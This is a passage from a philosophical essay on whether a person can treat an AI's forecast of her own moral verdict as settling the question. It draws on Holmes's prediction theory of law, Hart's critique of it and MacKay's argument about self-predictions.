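So far, other people or the AI have acted on the forecast, but the people whose judgment it predicts can read it too. A widow wondering whether the grief treatment is wrong might ask the AI what she will eventually decide, and take its answer as settling the question.

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law as prophecies of what the courts will do. He asked readers to imagine a "bad man" who cares nothing for ethics and wants only to know what will happen to him if he breaks a contract. A lawyer advising this client has to forecast a ruling, and on Holmes's view there is nothing more to know about the law. Under a similar theory of morality, "the treatment is permissible" would mean that society will accept it, and the AI's 70 percent would be the best available moral advice.

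The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the prediction theory of law cannot describe the judge's own position. A judge who asks what the law requires treats a rule as her reason for the ruling and isn't trying to predict what she will say. Hart compares her to a scorer in a game, whose decisions may be final but who is still trying to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer records, the scorer would have no rule to apply when deciding what to record.

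The widow is in the judge's position. If she reasons "I will conclude that it is permissible, so it is permissible", she has skipped the thinking whose outcome the AI was forecasting. If everyone in the country did this, the 70 percent would reflect what people expected one another to conclude, rather than about 35 million separate judgments of the treatment.

Holmes's defenders can answer that most people who consult a forecast aren't deciding the question. The widow's sister, who wants to know whether to mention the treatment, can use a forecast of the widow's verdict without confusion. Even judges sometimes rule by prediction. When an American federal court has to apply a state's law and the state's highest court hasn't settled the point, the federal judge tries to predict how that court would decide. This works because another court has the final word, but society has no higher court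 whose moral verdict it could predict.

The widow can still learn something from a forecast about herself. If the AI is usually right, "you will conclude that it is permissible" suggests that there are considerations she hasn't thought of yet and will find persuasive, so she has a reason to look for them. If she finds them, she can judge by them directly and no longer needs the forecast. If she finds none, the forecast may mean only that she will get used to the idea.

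Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in 1960 that a person can reject a prediction of her own choice without being mistaken, however well an onlooker could predict it in secret. Suppose a scientist reads her brain and works out what she will decide if nobody tells her the prediction. If she hears it and believes it, her brain changes, and the calculation no longer applies. The scientist could allow for this by finding a prediction that will be correct if she believes it. But that prediction may be false if she doesn't believe it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it.

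The fixed points described earlier show what he meant. If the conforming public believes a forecast of 30 percent, the forecast comes true. If they all dismiss it, 40 percent accept the treatment, so they were right to dismiss it. The AI cannot prove to these people that they must believe the number, because the number is correct only if they believe it.

MacKay's argument has two limits. It applies only when believing the prediction would make a difference. If a man's religion forbids the treatment and no forecast could change his mind, then a forecast that he will reject it is true whether or not he believes it, and he would be wrong to deny it. The argument also gives less freedom to one reader than to a whole public. If a million people have read the forecast of 30 percent and believe it, then about 30 percent will accept the treatment, and a single skeptic who expects 40 percent will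 be mistaken. But she can believe the forecast and still make up her own mind about the treatment.
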